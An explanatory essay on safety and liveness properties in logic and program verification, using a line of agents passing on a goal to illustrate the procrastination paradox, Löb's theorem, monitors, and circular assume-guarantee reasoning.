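# Safety and liveness goals when an agent delegates to successors

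## Agents, successors and two kinds of goal

In computer science, a safety goal requires that something bad never happens, such as a cash machine paying out more than the account holds. A liveness goal requires that something good eventually happens, such as the machine returning the card. Computer scientists drew the distinction in 1977 while looking for ways to prove programs correct, and they defined both kinds exactly over the next ten years.

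The two kinds of goal also behave differently when an agent can pass its goal on. An agent, in this literature, is any person or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its successor is the agent that acts next and inherits the goal, which may be a colleague, a newly built machine, or the same agent a moment later. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) makes the last case explicit by modelling a program's choice to rewrite its own code, or to leave it unchanged, as an action like any other. The paper is about artificial intelligence that improves itself, but the difficulty it describes would apply equally to a line of night watchmen.

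### The valve and the button

In a simple example, an endless line of agents is numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one for each time step. Each agent acts only at its own step, and the next agent is its successor. The agents share a valve and a button. At its step, an agent can open the valve, press the button, or do neither and leave both to its successor. A run is a complete record of what happens at every step.

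Suppose the whole line has two goals. The first is that no agent ever opens the valve. The second is that some agent presses the button at some time, with no limit on when. A goal like the second, of the form "at some time X happens", is called an eventual goal and is the simplest kind of liveness goal.

Keeping the valve shut is the easy case. If every agent keeps it shut at its own step, the goal holds over the entire endless run, because any violation would have to happen at one of those steps. Each agent has a definite share of the work, and the shares add up to the goal. If the valve does open, it first opens at a particular step, and one agent opened it.

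The button goal is not divided into shares among the agents. Agent 0 does not have to press, since agent 1 has the same goal and could press just as well. Agent 0 may have a better use for the step, so it defers, leaving the goal to a successor instead of achieving it now. Agent 1 defers to agent 2 for the same reason. If this goes on forever, nobody presses, and every agent was wrong to expect that a later one would. Yet it is hard to say which agent is at fault. Agent 1000's deferral did not make the goal unachievable, because a single press at step 1001 would still have achieved it, and the same is true of every other agent's deferral.

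A little notation shows what has gone wrong. Let $b_n$ stand for "agent $n$ or some later agent presses the button". Whatever happens, these statements obey the rule

$$b_n \leftrightarrow (\text{agent } n \text{ presses}) \lor b_{n+1}.$$

Suppose that nobody ever presses, and that all the agents believe their $b_n$ anyway. The rule still holds at every single step, since each belief rests on the next one. An agent who checks its expectations against its successor's will find them in perfect agreement. Do the same for the valve, with $v_n$ for "the valve stays shut from step $n$ on", and the rule becomes

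$$v_n \leftrightarrow (\text{agent } n \text{ keeps it shut}) \land v_{n+1}.$$

Here, too, the beliefs support one another. But if every agent keeps the valve shut, the beliefs are true. Agents who trust their successors and check only one step ahead will be right that the valve stays shut, but they may be wrong that someone will press the button.

It matters that the line is endless. If it stopped at agent 100, that agent would have nobody to defer to and would have to press, and the other agents' expectations would be based on that.

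Fallenstein and Soares present the button example with a single agent that never changes. The agent reasons that if it does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. The goal is achieved in both cases, so the agent concludes that it need not press now. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

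In this simple case, it seems the agent should notice the repetition and press. If deferring is right now, it will be right at every later step too, so deferring now means deferring for ever. This reasoning helps much less when successors differ from their predecessors. An agent that builds a cleverer successor usually cannot work out what it will do, and has to rely on a general assurance such as "my successor acts only on good arguments". Logic is needed to work out how much the agent can conclude from that assurance.

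### Theories, proofs and trust

The formal work makes "good argument" exact by having agents act on proofs. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent has a fallback, a default action such as doing nothing, and departs from it only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it suits reasoning about a successor's source code. They also point out that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This single example does not show how general the problem is, but it is some evidence against blaming the proofs.

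A theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. A machine must be able to recognise the axioms and check each use of a rule, so that it can verify any proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms govern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. They also include induction, which says that if 0 has some property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 from these axioms takes only a few lines. The theory an agent reasons in determines what the agent can prove.

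A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is the stronger condition, as an example with the line of agents shows. Suppose a theory's axioms are "agent 0 does not press", "agent 1 does not press" and so on without end, plus "some agent presses". The theory is unsound because no ordinary line of agents satisfies all of these axioms. But it is consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many axioms, and a line in which a later agent presses satisfies any finite number of them.

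Now suppose agent 6 reasons in a theory $T$, and knows that agent 7 will touch the machinery only after finding a proof, in a theory $T'$, of some sentence φ, say "this leaves the valve shut". What agent 6 wants to know is φ. What it actually knows is that agent 7 will have a proof of φ. To get from one to the other it needs the trust axiom:

*If the successor's theory proves φ, then φ.*

There is one such axiom for each φ. Logicians call the whole set a reflection principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents it as the way for a theory to express soundness, since arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

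The trust axiom makes the agent's theory inconsistent when $T$ and $T'$ are the same theory. If φ is "0 = 1", the axiom becomes "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because 0 is not 1, this amounts to "the theory is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency. An agent that adopts the trust axiom for its own theory therefore reasons in an inconsistent theory, which proves everything, including that opening the valve keeps it shut.

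Löb's theorem goes further. Martin Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier about sentences that assert their own provability. It shows that a consistent theory of this kind proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only when it already proves φ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses, everything Peano Arithmetic proves about the numbers is true, yet Peano Arithmetic cannot prove every statement of this form. It proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves 2 + 2 = 4, but it does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

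The reason resembles an old trick, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". If S is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown what S states, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. The trick fails in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define "true", but it can define "provable", and Gödel's methods yield a sentence S that the theory proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". If S is provable, then the theory also proves that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of φ. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves "if S is provable, then φ is provable". With the trust axiom "if φ is provable, then φ", it then proves "if S is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to S. So S is provable, and φ follows.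 Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1".

A consistent theory cannot adopt the trust axiom for itself, so an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it is awkward because a successor with the same theory and goal ought to be the easiest to approve. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same lack of trust can also usefully stop an agent from putting off its goal. In their button story, the agent presses the button unless it can justify deferral. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot do this, so it presses.

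Different theories also cannot prove one another's consistency in a ring, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. If $T_0$ proves that $T_1$ is consistent, $T_1$ proves that $T_2$ is consistent, and so on until the last theory proves that $T_0$ is consistent, then $T_0$ can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. However, there are infinite sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Some trust can therefore pass along an infinite sequence, and whether it is enough depends on the goal.

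### For-every and there-exists sentences

A for-every sentence has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where a machine can check P(n) for any given n. An example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", since a computer can try all the pairs for any particular even number. A there-exists sentence has the form "for some number n, P(n)", with the same condition on P. An example is "some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors". Logicians call the first kind Π1 and the second Σ1. Negating a sentence of either kind gives a sentence of the other.

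Suppose the world is computable, meaning that a computer could simulate the line and work out everything that happens up to any step t. The valve goal is then a for-every sentence: for every t, no agent opens the valve up to step t, which can be checked for each t. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* makes the same observation about the goal "do not destroy the world", provided that only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. The button goal is a there-exists sentence: for some t, agent t presses the button.

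Because of the proviso, the valve goal would not have this form if no machine could tell whether the valve was open at step 7. Some goals fit neither form. For example, "Whenever the lamp lights, some later agent presses the button" puts a there-exists claim inside a for-every claim.

What an agent can conclude from a theory's proofs depends heavily on the kind of sentence proved. If a theory proves that the valve never opens, but agent 40 opens it, a simulation of the line through step 40 will show this. Anyone can write that simulation out as a proof, in the theory, that agent 40 opens the valve. The theory would then prove both that the valve never opens and that it does, which a consistent theory cannot do. Any for-every sentence that a consistent theory proves is therefore true. An agent that believes only that its successor's theory is consistent can thus accept the successor's proof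 that the valve never opens.

No such argument works for the goal that some agent presses the button. Suppose a theory proves that some agent presses it, but none ever does. The theory can also prove, for each particular step, that the agent at that step does not press. This need not cause a contradiction, because the theory never proves of any particular step that the agent there does press. *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes a purely mathematical example as an exercise, using Peano Arithmetic. Logicians encode proofs as numbers, so "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" can be written as "there is a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Suppose we add this false sentence to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, Peano Arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore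 consistent. It proves that such a number exists, but for each particular number it also proves that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

To rely on a successor about the button, an agent therefore needs to believe that the successor's theory proves no false there-exists sentences, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Logicians call such a theory 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that 1-consistency also guarantees that any theorem of the mixed form "for every m there is some n" is true, so the lamp goal requires no more trust than the goal of a single press.

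A theory can affirm that a press happens at some time, deny it for each particular time, and still be consistent, because of the models it allows. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers are the intended model of arithmetic, but there are also nonstandard models, which add extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Burgess (2012), in *Nonstandard Models*, derives their existence from the compactness theorem, by which a collection of axioms has a model whenever every finite selection from it has one. The theorem applies to the axioms of arithmetic together with "some agent presses" and the endless list of "agent n does not press". Any finite selection from these has an ordinary model, in which the press comes late enough. So the whole collection has a model too, and there the press happens at one of the extra numbers, after every step that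 an actual agent will ever occupy. Adding axioms cannot exclude such models from a theory of arithmetic as long as Gödel's first theorem still applies to it.

An agent that believes its successor's proof about the button may be believing in a press at a time like that. Can an endless line of agents trust their successors enough to pass on an eventual goal safely, or does trust that strong always run out or lead to deferral? If it does, the goal or the agents must change. One could set a deadline, give the line a countdown that must stop, tell the agents that the line will end but not when, or make a late press worth less than an early one. Each change gets the button pressed under some conditions but gives up part of what "at some time" originally allowed.

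## 1977 to 1987: safety and liveness defined

The terms safety and liveness come from work on programs with several processes, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The processes take their steps in no fixed order, so such a program has too many possible runs to test them all. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, expected any such program to contain subtle errors unless somebody had proved it correct.

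Robert Floyd had published a method in 1967 for proving two claims about programs with a single process. Partial correctness means that if the program stops, it stops with the right result, and termination means that it does stop. But operating systems are not meant to stop, and neither were most of the algorithms that interested Lamport. Lamport (2024) recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he therefore had to generalise partial correctness to safety and termination to liveness. He took the two words from Petri nets, a notation for systems of interacting parts, where they have somewhat different meanings.

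Lamport's opening example is a buffer that holds a limited number of messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The safety claim is that nobody adds to a full buffer or takes from an empty one. The liveness claim is that the number of messages sent and received grows without limit. Two processes that did nothing would satisfy the safety claim but not the liveness claim. To prove the liveness claim, Lamport had to limit himself to runs in which every process that has not halted keeps taking steps, an assumption called fairness. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), pointed out that safety proofs don't need this assumption, because a safety property that holds when every process gets its turn also holds when some do not. The line of agents needs the same assumption for its button, which means there must always be a next agent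 and it must get its step.

### Always and eventually

Owicki and Lamport wrote their claims in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced to computer science in 1977. It adds two operators to ordinary logic. □P, or "always P", means that P holds now and at every later time. ◇P, or "eventually P", means that P holds now or at some later time. If σ is a run and $\sigma^{(i)}$ is what remains of it from step $i$ on, the exact definitions are

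$$\sigma \models \Box P \iff \sigma^{(i)} \models P \text{ for every } i \ge 0,$$

$$\sigma \models \Diamond P \iff \sigma^{(i)} \models P \text{ for some } i \ge 0,$$

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Each operator can replace the other with the help of "not": P happens at some time exactly when it is not always absent, so ◇P is the same as ¬□¬P.

The valve goal is now □¬open and the button goal is ◇press. Combining the operators turns "whenever the lamp lights, some later agent presses the button" into □(lamp → ◇press), which Owicki and Lamport read as "lamp leads to press". The formula also allows the press to come at the same moment the lamp lights.

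In the button example, agent $n$'s belief $b_n$ is ◇press evaluated at step $n$. The rule that connected $b_n$ with $b_{n+1}$ is a law of temporal logic, but the definition of ◇ also requires that somebody actually press the button at some step $i$.

### Exact definitions

In 1977, safety and liveness had only informal descriptions. Lamport defined safety formally in 1984, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) did the same for liveness. The paper treats a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

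A safety property forbids a "bad thing", and on their definition the bad thing must be irremediable. If a run violates the property, it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can make up for it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ steps of σ, and $\sigma_i\beta$ for those steps followed by an endless continuation β. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

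With a liveness property, no finite history is irremediable. P is a liveness property if, for every finite history α,

$$\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

If agent 40 opens the valve, the run has violated the valve goal whatever happens next. No finite series of deferrals violates the button goal, so it was hard to blame any one agent when nobody pressed the button.

"Good" and "bad" are not value judgements here, so "nobody ever presses the button" is also a safety property. Alpern and Schneider argue that liveness cannot be defined more loosely, because a finite history with no acceptable continuation would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids.

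Alpern and Schneider also considered stricter definitions. One, absolute liveness, requires that a run satisfying the property still satisfies it when any finite history is added before it. The button goal passes this test. The lamp goal fails because a run in which nothing happens satisfies it, but not if the run follows a history in which the lamp has just lit. They kept the broader definition because they wanted goals like the lamp goal to count as liveness. A successor can take up the button goal without knowing the past, but for the lamp goal it has to know whether the button still has to be pressed for an earlier lighting.

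Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that definitions of safety and liveness are correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts. In *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987), they discuss a rival definition that counts "p until q" as liveness. They regard this property as a mixture of safety and liveness, because it does not allow p to stop holding before q occurs.

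### Splitting a goal into its two parts

The goal "some agent presses the button, and no agent opens the valve before then" combines a safety property (no agent opens the valve before the button is pressed) with a liveness property (some agent eventually presses the button), but is itself neither. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

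Their proof follows Gordon Plotkin's suggestion to apply topology, which studies nearness without measuring distances, to sets of runs. Two runs are near each other if they agree for a long time from the start. A set of runs is open if every run in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership for all runs that share it. A set is closed if the runs outside it form an open set. Any run outside a closed set therefore has a finite beginning that rules it out, as the definition of safety requires. A set is dense if every finite history is the beginning of some run in it, which is the definition of liveness.

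Now let P be any property. Let $\bar P$, the closure of P, be the set of runs whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some run in P. The closure contains P. It is closed, because a run outside it has a beginning that no run in P shares, and that beginning keeps out every other run that starts the same way. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside $\bar P$. The only runs in both $\bar P$ and L are those in P, so

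$$P = \bar P \cap L.$$

It remains to show that L is dense. Let α be any finite history. If some run in P begins with α, that run is in L. If none does, every run that begins with α is outside $\bar P$, and so is in L. In both cases L contains a run that begins with α, so L is dense.

The proof splits U into its closure, which is the safety part, and a liveness part L. A finite history can still grow into a run in U as long as nobody has opened the valve before a first press, so the closure is "no agent opens the valve before a first press". A run with no press satisfies this if the valve stays shut. Since each agent opens the valve, presses the button or does neither, the only run in the closure but not in U is the one in which every agent does neither, forever. L contains every run except this one, so it adds only the requirement that the agents not defer forever. Alpern and Schneider treat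 goals of this shape with a stronger liveness part, "the press eventually happens", which works equally well because a goal can split in more than one way.

The conjunction of two safety goals is always a safety goal, but two liveness goals can contradict each other, as "from some time on, every agent presses" and "from some time on, no agent presses" do. Alpern and Schneider used such pairs to show that every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties, as long as there is more than one possible state. The valve goal, for example, combines "the valve never opens, or from some time on every agent presses" with "the valve never opens, or from some time on every agent does nothing". No finite history violates either half, but together they forbid the valve from ever opening. If an agent gave each half to a different successor, both successors could put off their work indefinitely.

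### Goals that a fixed number of steps settles

The valve goal is closed. The button goal is open, because a press guarantees it whatever follows. Some goals are both, such as "some agent presses by step 100". When only finitely many events are possible at each step, a goal is both open and closed exactly when, for some fixed $N$, the first $N$ steps of any run settle whether it is met. *On Clopen Specifications* ("clopen" means both closed and open) applies this topological fact to the automatic checking of programs.

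If the first $N$ steps always settle a goal, the goal is both open and closed, because those steps guarantee success in every run that achieves it and guarantee failure in every other run.

For the other direction, suppose that a goal is both open and closed. Then every run has a finite beginning that settles whether it achieves the goal. Openness gives this beginning when the run achieves the goal, and closedness gives it when the run does not. Call a finite history undecided if some of its continuations achieve the goal and others do not. If no fixed number of steps were enough to settle every run, there would be undecided histories of every length. Only finitely many events are possible at step 0, so at least one of them must start infinitely many undecided histories. After choosing such an event, we can choose one for step 1 in the same way, then step 2, and so on. This gives an endless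 run with no finite beginning that settles the goal, which is a contradiction.

It matters that the number of possible events is finite. Suppose agent 0 can announce any number above zero, and the goal is for the agent with that number to press. Every run settles this goal at some step, such as step 7 if the number was 7, but there is no single step by which all runs have settled it.

Adding a deadline therefore greatly changes an eventual goal. A missed press becomes a violation that a particular step makes final, just as opening the valve is.

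### Infinitely often, and from some time on

Some goals, unlike a single press, cannot be achieved by any finite history. "Agents press the button infinitely often" is □◇press, and "from some time on, the valve stays shut" is ◇□shut. Both are liveness properties on Alpern and Schneider's definition, since any finite history can continue in a way that achieves them. But neither is open or closed, because no finite history guarantees them or rules them out. For example, a million presses do not guarantee infinitely many, and a million deferrals do not rule them out. An agent who presses the button completes the single-press goal for all its successors, but if the goal is infinitely many presses, it hands on the same task it received.

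*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, by Manna and Pnueli, places these goals one level above the simple ones. "Infinitely often" is the intersection of an endless series of open sets (at least one press, at least two presses, and so on). "From some time on" is the union of an endless series of closed sets (shut from step 0, shut from step 1, and so on). The documentation of Spot, a software library that sorts formulas into Manna and Pnueli's classes, lists "infinitely often" under recurrence, "from some time on" under persistence, and eventual goals under guarantee.

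The order of the operators also affects how much an agent must trust its successor's theory. "Infinitely often" has the same "for every m there is some n" form as the lamp goal, so 1-consistency is enough for it too. "From some time on" reverses the order, and a 1-consistent theory can prove a false statement of that form.

### Invariants and countdowns

Safety and liveness also require different kinds of proof. To prove that something always holds, one looks for an invariant, a claim that is true at the start and that no step can make false. If the invariant implies the safety property, the proof is complete.

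Consider a small program that waits $N$ times and then presses a button. The variable $n$ starts at $N$ and holds the number of waits left, while $k$ starts at 0 and counts the waits so far. While $n$ is above 0, each step subtracts 1 from $n$ and adds 1 to $k$. When $n$ is 0, the program presses the button and halts.

The safety claim is that the button goes down only after exactly $N$ waits, so that whenever it is down, $k = N$. This claim cannot serve as the invariant itself. Suppose that $N$ is 5, $n$ is 0, $k$ is 3 and the button is up. The claim holds, but the next step presses the button after only three waits. The program never reaches this state, but somebody who checks only single steps has no way of knowing that. A stronger claim excludes the state:

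*$n + k = N$, and if the button is down, then $n = 0$.*

At the start, $n$ is $N$, $k$ is 0 and the button is up, so the claim holds. Waiting moves 1 from $n$ to $k$, which keeps the sum the same. Pressing happens only when $n$ is 0 and changes neither number. The claim is therefore an invariant. It implies the safety claim because if the button is down, $n$ is 0, so $k$ must be $N$.

A proof about several processes must also show that no step by one process can make a claim about another false. The number of these checks in principle grows with the square of the program's length, but most are trivial. For one of his longer examples, Lamport had to make only 11 of a possible 418.

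The liveness claim is that the program eventually presses the button. The invariant does not prove this, since it would also hold for a program that never moved. The proof needs a quantity that goes down, and $n$ is the obvious choice. Each wait lowers $n$ by 1, and a whole number cannot go down forever, so at some point $n$ is 0 and the next step presses the button. The same argument works for any well-founded ordering, meaning one with no endless descent. Lamport called such proofs "counting down", though he used a stricter condition that allowed only finitely many elements below each one.

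Suppose now that $N$ could have been any number. The program still presses in every run, but no single time limit covers every run. Lamport's proof rules had a weaker form, which establishes only what must happen within some finite limit, and a stronger form without that restriction. He used a countdown like this to show the difference. He also noted that, for real programs, knowing that something must eventually happen is not enough, because people need it to happen within a reasonable time.

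Owicki and Lamport arrange liveness proofs as diagrams of "leads to" claims. Each claim leads to one of the claims below it, and every path ends at the goal. The diagram is finite and has no loops, so the longest remaining path to the goal gets shorter with each step.

In a 1987 paper, Alpern and Schneider explain why the two kinds of proof go with the two kinds of property. They describe a property by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run one step at a time and accepts it if the machine passes through accepting states infinitely often. For U it needs only two states, "waiting" and "done", and only "done" is accepting. The machine stays in "waiting" while agents defer and moves to "done" at a press. If somebody opens the valve first, it has no move to make. The machine can therefore reject a run either by running out of moves or by staying forever in non-accepting states.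 An invariant is enough to show that a program never causes the machine to run out of moves. To show that the machine does not stay forever in non-accepting states, one also needs a quantity that decreases for as long as it remains in them. This result covers properties that such a machine can describe with at most one possible move for each thing it reads, which excludes "from some time on".

A modified waiting program could allow each step, while $n$ is above 0, either to wait as before or to change nothing, which is deferral. The safety proof still holds, because a step that changes nothing cannot make an invariant false, but the liveness proof fails, because $n$ could stay at 3 forever. A line of agents that passes on a countdown with the goal can prevent this only if every agent is required to lower the countdown.

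### What a monitor can enforce

These proofs depend on knowing the program's instructions. Without that knowledge, one can still run the program under a monitor, which watches each step and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Many firewalls and operating systems protect files and networks this way. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

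The reason is that such a monitor observes only the current run, so it must judge that run without comparing it with others that the program might have produced. This excludes some security rules. For example, whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what it would have done if the secret had been different. The monitor also can't observe the future. If a history is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must reject it even if a later step could make it acceptable, because the program might stop before that step. Any rejection also happens after finitely many steps. Every run that the monitor rejects therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

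Schneider illustrates the limit with a shop. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything except providing the service. But it cannot make the shop provide the service, because the shop can simply do nothing. In the same way, a monitor could stop any agent that reaches for the valve, but it cannot get the button pressed by stopping an agent that defers.

Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as the rule that nobody may have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected after a finite time, but the monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Basin and colleagues (2012) added this distinction to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those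 it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock.

Other researchers studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. These monitors can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. A monitor of this kind watching the line of agents could wait and then press the button itself, but only if it did not also defer.

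## 1981 to 2021: program components that rely on one another

Programmers would like to prove each part of a large system correct separately. But a part usually works only if the parts around it work correctly, and those parts may in turn rely on it. Suppose component A meets its specification if B does, and B meets its specification if A does. *A Logical View of Composition* describes the inference that both meet their specifications as "obviously (and intriguingly) circular". This inference is unsound in general, but it is sound for safety properties under some extra conditions.

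Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem of this kind, a 1981 result about the safety properties of processes that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport's own example has two processes. One controls a variable $c$ and repeatedly copies $d$ into it, and the other controls $d$ and repeatedly copies $c$ into it. Both variables start at 0.

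Suppose the first process guarantees that $c$ always equals 0 if $d$ always does, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees hold, and the circular conclusion that $c$ and $d$ always equal 0 is correct. Now suppose the first process guarantees instead that $c$ eventually equals 1 if $d$ eventually does, and the second again guarantees the reverse. These guarantees also hold, as long as a 1 stays in place until the other process copies it. But the circular conclusion that $c$ and $d$ eventually equal 1 is wrong, because each process waits for the other to produce the first 1, so both variables stay at 0 forever.

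### Why nobody breaks a safety promise first

The obvious way to write a conditional promise is "E implies M", where E is what the component assumes about its environment and M is what it guarantees. Abadi and Lamport found this wording too weak, because a component can violate M first and be excused when the environment violates E later. If $c$ became 1 at step 5 and $d$ became 1 at step 9, both safety promises would count as kept, since the condition in each is false. They therefore required the guarantee to outlast the assumption by one step:

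$$\text{for every } n:\quad E \text{ holds through step } n \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ holds through step } n+1.$$

A property holds "through step $n$" if the first $n$ steps can still continue into a run that satisfies it. The stronger wording is no harder for the component to satisfy, because the component could exploit the weaker one only by predicting that the environment would misbehave.

The safety rule now follows by induction on time. Before the first step, nothing has happened, so both promises hold. Suppose both hold through step $n$. Since $d$ has been 0 through step $n$, the first process keeps $c$ at 0 through step $n+1$. Since $c$ has been 0 through step $n$, the second process does the same for $d$. Both promises therefore hold through every step. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, so both promises hold forever.

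The extra step matters because if each guarantee only had to hold as long as its assumption, both processes could write a 1 at step 5, and neither would have broken its guarantee before the other.

In the liveness case, the induction still works, but it proves almost nothing. "$c$ eventually equals 1" holds through step $n$ whatever the first $n$ steps were, because $c$ could still become 1 afterwards. The argument fails at its last step, which infers that the property holds for the whole run because it holds for every finite beginning. Abadi and Lamport describe the violations as "sins of omission" that do not happen at any particular instant, so neither process is the first to commit one.

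Their general theorem, which covers any number of components, does allow a component to promise liveness, but a proof that another component's assumption is met may use only the closure, or safety part, of that promise.

Components that rely on one another often need to assume only safety properties about each other. Abadi and Lamport describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers $a$ and $b$ by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, so that 12 and 18 both end up as 6. One process changes $a$ and the other changes $b$. In a realistic version, the first process copies $b$, compares the copy with $a$, and then subtracts the copy. It would subtract an outdated number if $b$ changed in between, so it relies on $b$ not changing while $a$ is larger. The second process relies on $a$ not changing while $b$ is larger. Each process can satisfy the other's assumption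 only if its own copy is up to date, so the reliance is circular, but everything they assume about each other is a safety property. Each process can then guarantee on its own that it will eventually subtract when its number is the larger one.

### McMillan's repair

Some components do depend on one another for liveness. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) gives the example of a processor that starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, regardless of program order. An instruction in unit A may wait for a result from unit B, and at another time an instruction in B may wait for A. To prove that A always eventually produces a result, one has to assume that B does, and vice versa.

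McMillan's rule concerns promises of the form □p ("always p"). The statement p may itself contain "eventually", as in "if an instruction is waiting now, its inputs eventually arrive". The promises also need a well-founded ranking. For each promise □p and each time $t$, one then has to prove:

*If all the promised statements were true at every time before $t$, and those ranked below p are also true at $t$, then p is true at $t$.*

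If this works for every promise, all the promises hold. If one failed, there would be an earliest time at which some promised statement was false, and among the statements false at that time there would be one with no false statement ranked below it. Everything that statement relies on would be true, so it would be true too, a contradiction.

The "first to break" argument also works for liveness. If an instruction waits forever, the failure can be placed at the first time when the instruction was waiting and its inputs were never going to arrive. No finite part of the run can show that the wait will last forever, so nobody watching could identify that time.

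In the processor, McMillan had to prove that inputs eventually arrive and that results eventually come out. The instruction that produces an input always enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that needs it, so the claim about inputs at time $t$ relies on results only for instructions that entered earlier. The claim about results at time $t$ relies on inputs at the same time, which the ranking allows. McMillan also had to assume that the circuits that share out access to common parts do so fairly. The proof then reduced to five small problems, which a computer solved in 3.2 seconds, and it covered processors with any number of registers and execution units.

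Suppose each copying process promises that, at every time, its variable will equal 1 then or later. The proof works for any time after the start, because if $d$ was going to equal 1 at the previous time or later, the first process will copy that 1. At time 0 there is no earlier time to rely on, so the rule requires a proof that $c$ eventually equals 1 without assuming anything about $d$. That claim is false, so the rule rejects the argument. The endless line of agents that all defer breaks the rule from the start, because each agent relies on a later one and the rule allows reliance only on earlier times.

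Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used a computer to check that the rule is sound. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines several rules that are sound for both safety and liveness, and finds simple true claims, typically about liveness, that they cannot prove.

### Löb's rule and counting steps

Programs that store functions in memory create a circular definition. A stored function may read memory that holds other functions, so the claim that a memory cell always holds a well-behaved function relies on a definition of "well-behaved" that itself depends on what the memory holds. In 2001, Appel and McAllester published a solution called step-indexing. It defines being well-behaved for $n$ more steps in terms of being well-behaved for $n-1$ steps, so the definition ends at 0. Every claim has a number, called the step-index,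 and counts as true if it holds at every index.

Iris, a widely used logic for proving programs correct, hides the index behind an operator ▷, read "later". ▷P holds at index $n$ if P holds at $n-1$, and it always holds at index 0. This gives a proof principle known as Löb's rule:

$$(\triangleright P \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P.$$

To prove P, one may assume that P holds later, written ▷P. This rule has the same shape as Löb's theorem, with "later" in place of "provable", and it follows by induction on the index. Suppose ▷P implies P. At index 0, ▷P always holds, so P does too. If P holds at index $n$, then ▷P holds at $n+1$, and so does P. A logic that accepted "▷P implies P" for every P would prove everything, as with the trust axiom.

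*Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what this kind of reasoning can miss. A programmer wraps a slow function in a second function that keeps a table of earlier results. When the table has no entry for an input, the wrapper should compute the result and store it. If it mistakenly calls itself with the same input instead, the new call finds no entry either and does the same, so the wrapper never returns. Step-indexed logics could still prove the wrapper correct, in the sense that any result it returns is one the original function could return. The proof is short with Löb's rule, which lets us assume that the claim holds after one program step. The program takes a step to reach the next call, so the assumption covers that call. The proof is valid, but it establishes only a safety property and doesn't show that the wrapper ever returns.

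Spies and colleagues show that we cannot prove a program terminates by showing, for every index $i$, that another program known to stop can match its next $i$ steps. Suppose the first program is an endless loop, and the second picks any number $n$, takes $n$ steps and stops. For every $i$, the second program can match the first $i$ steps of the loop by picking a large enough $n$. The claim therefore holds at every index even though the loop never stops, because the choice of $n$ can depend on $i$, and no single $n$ works for every $i$.

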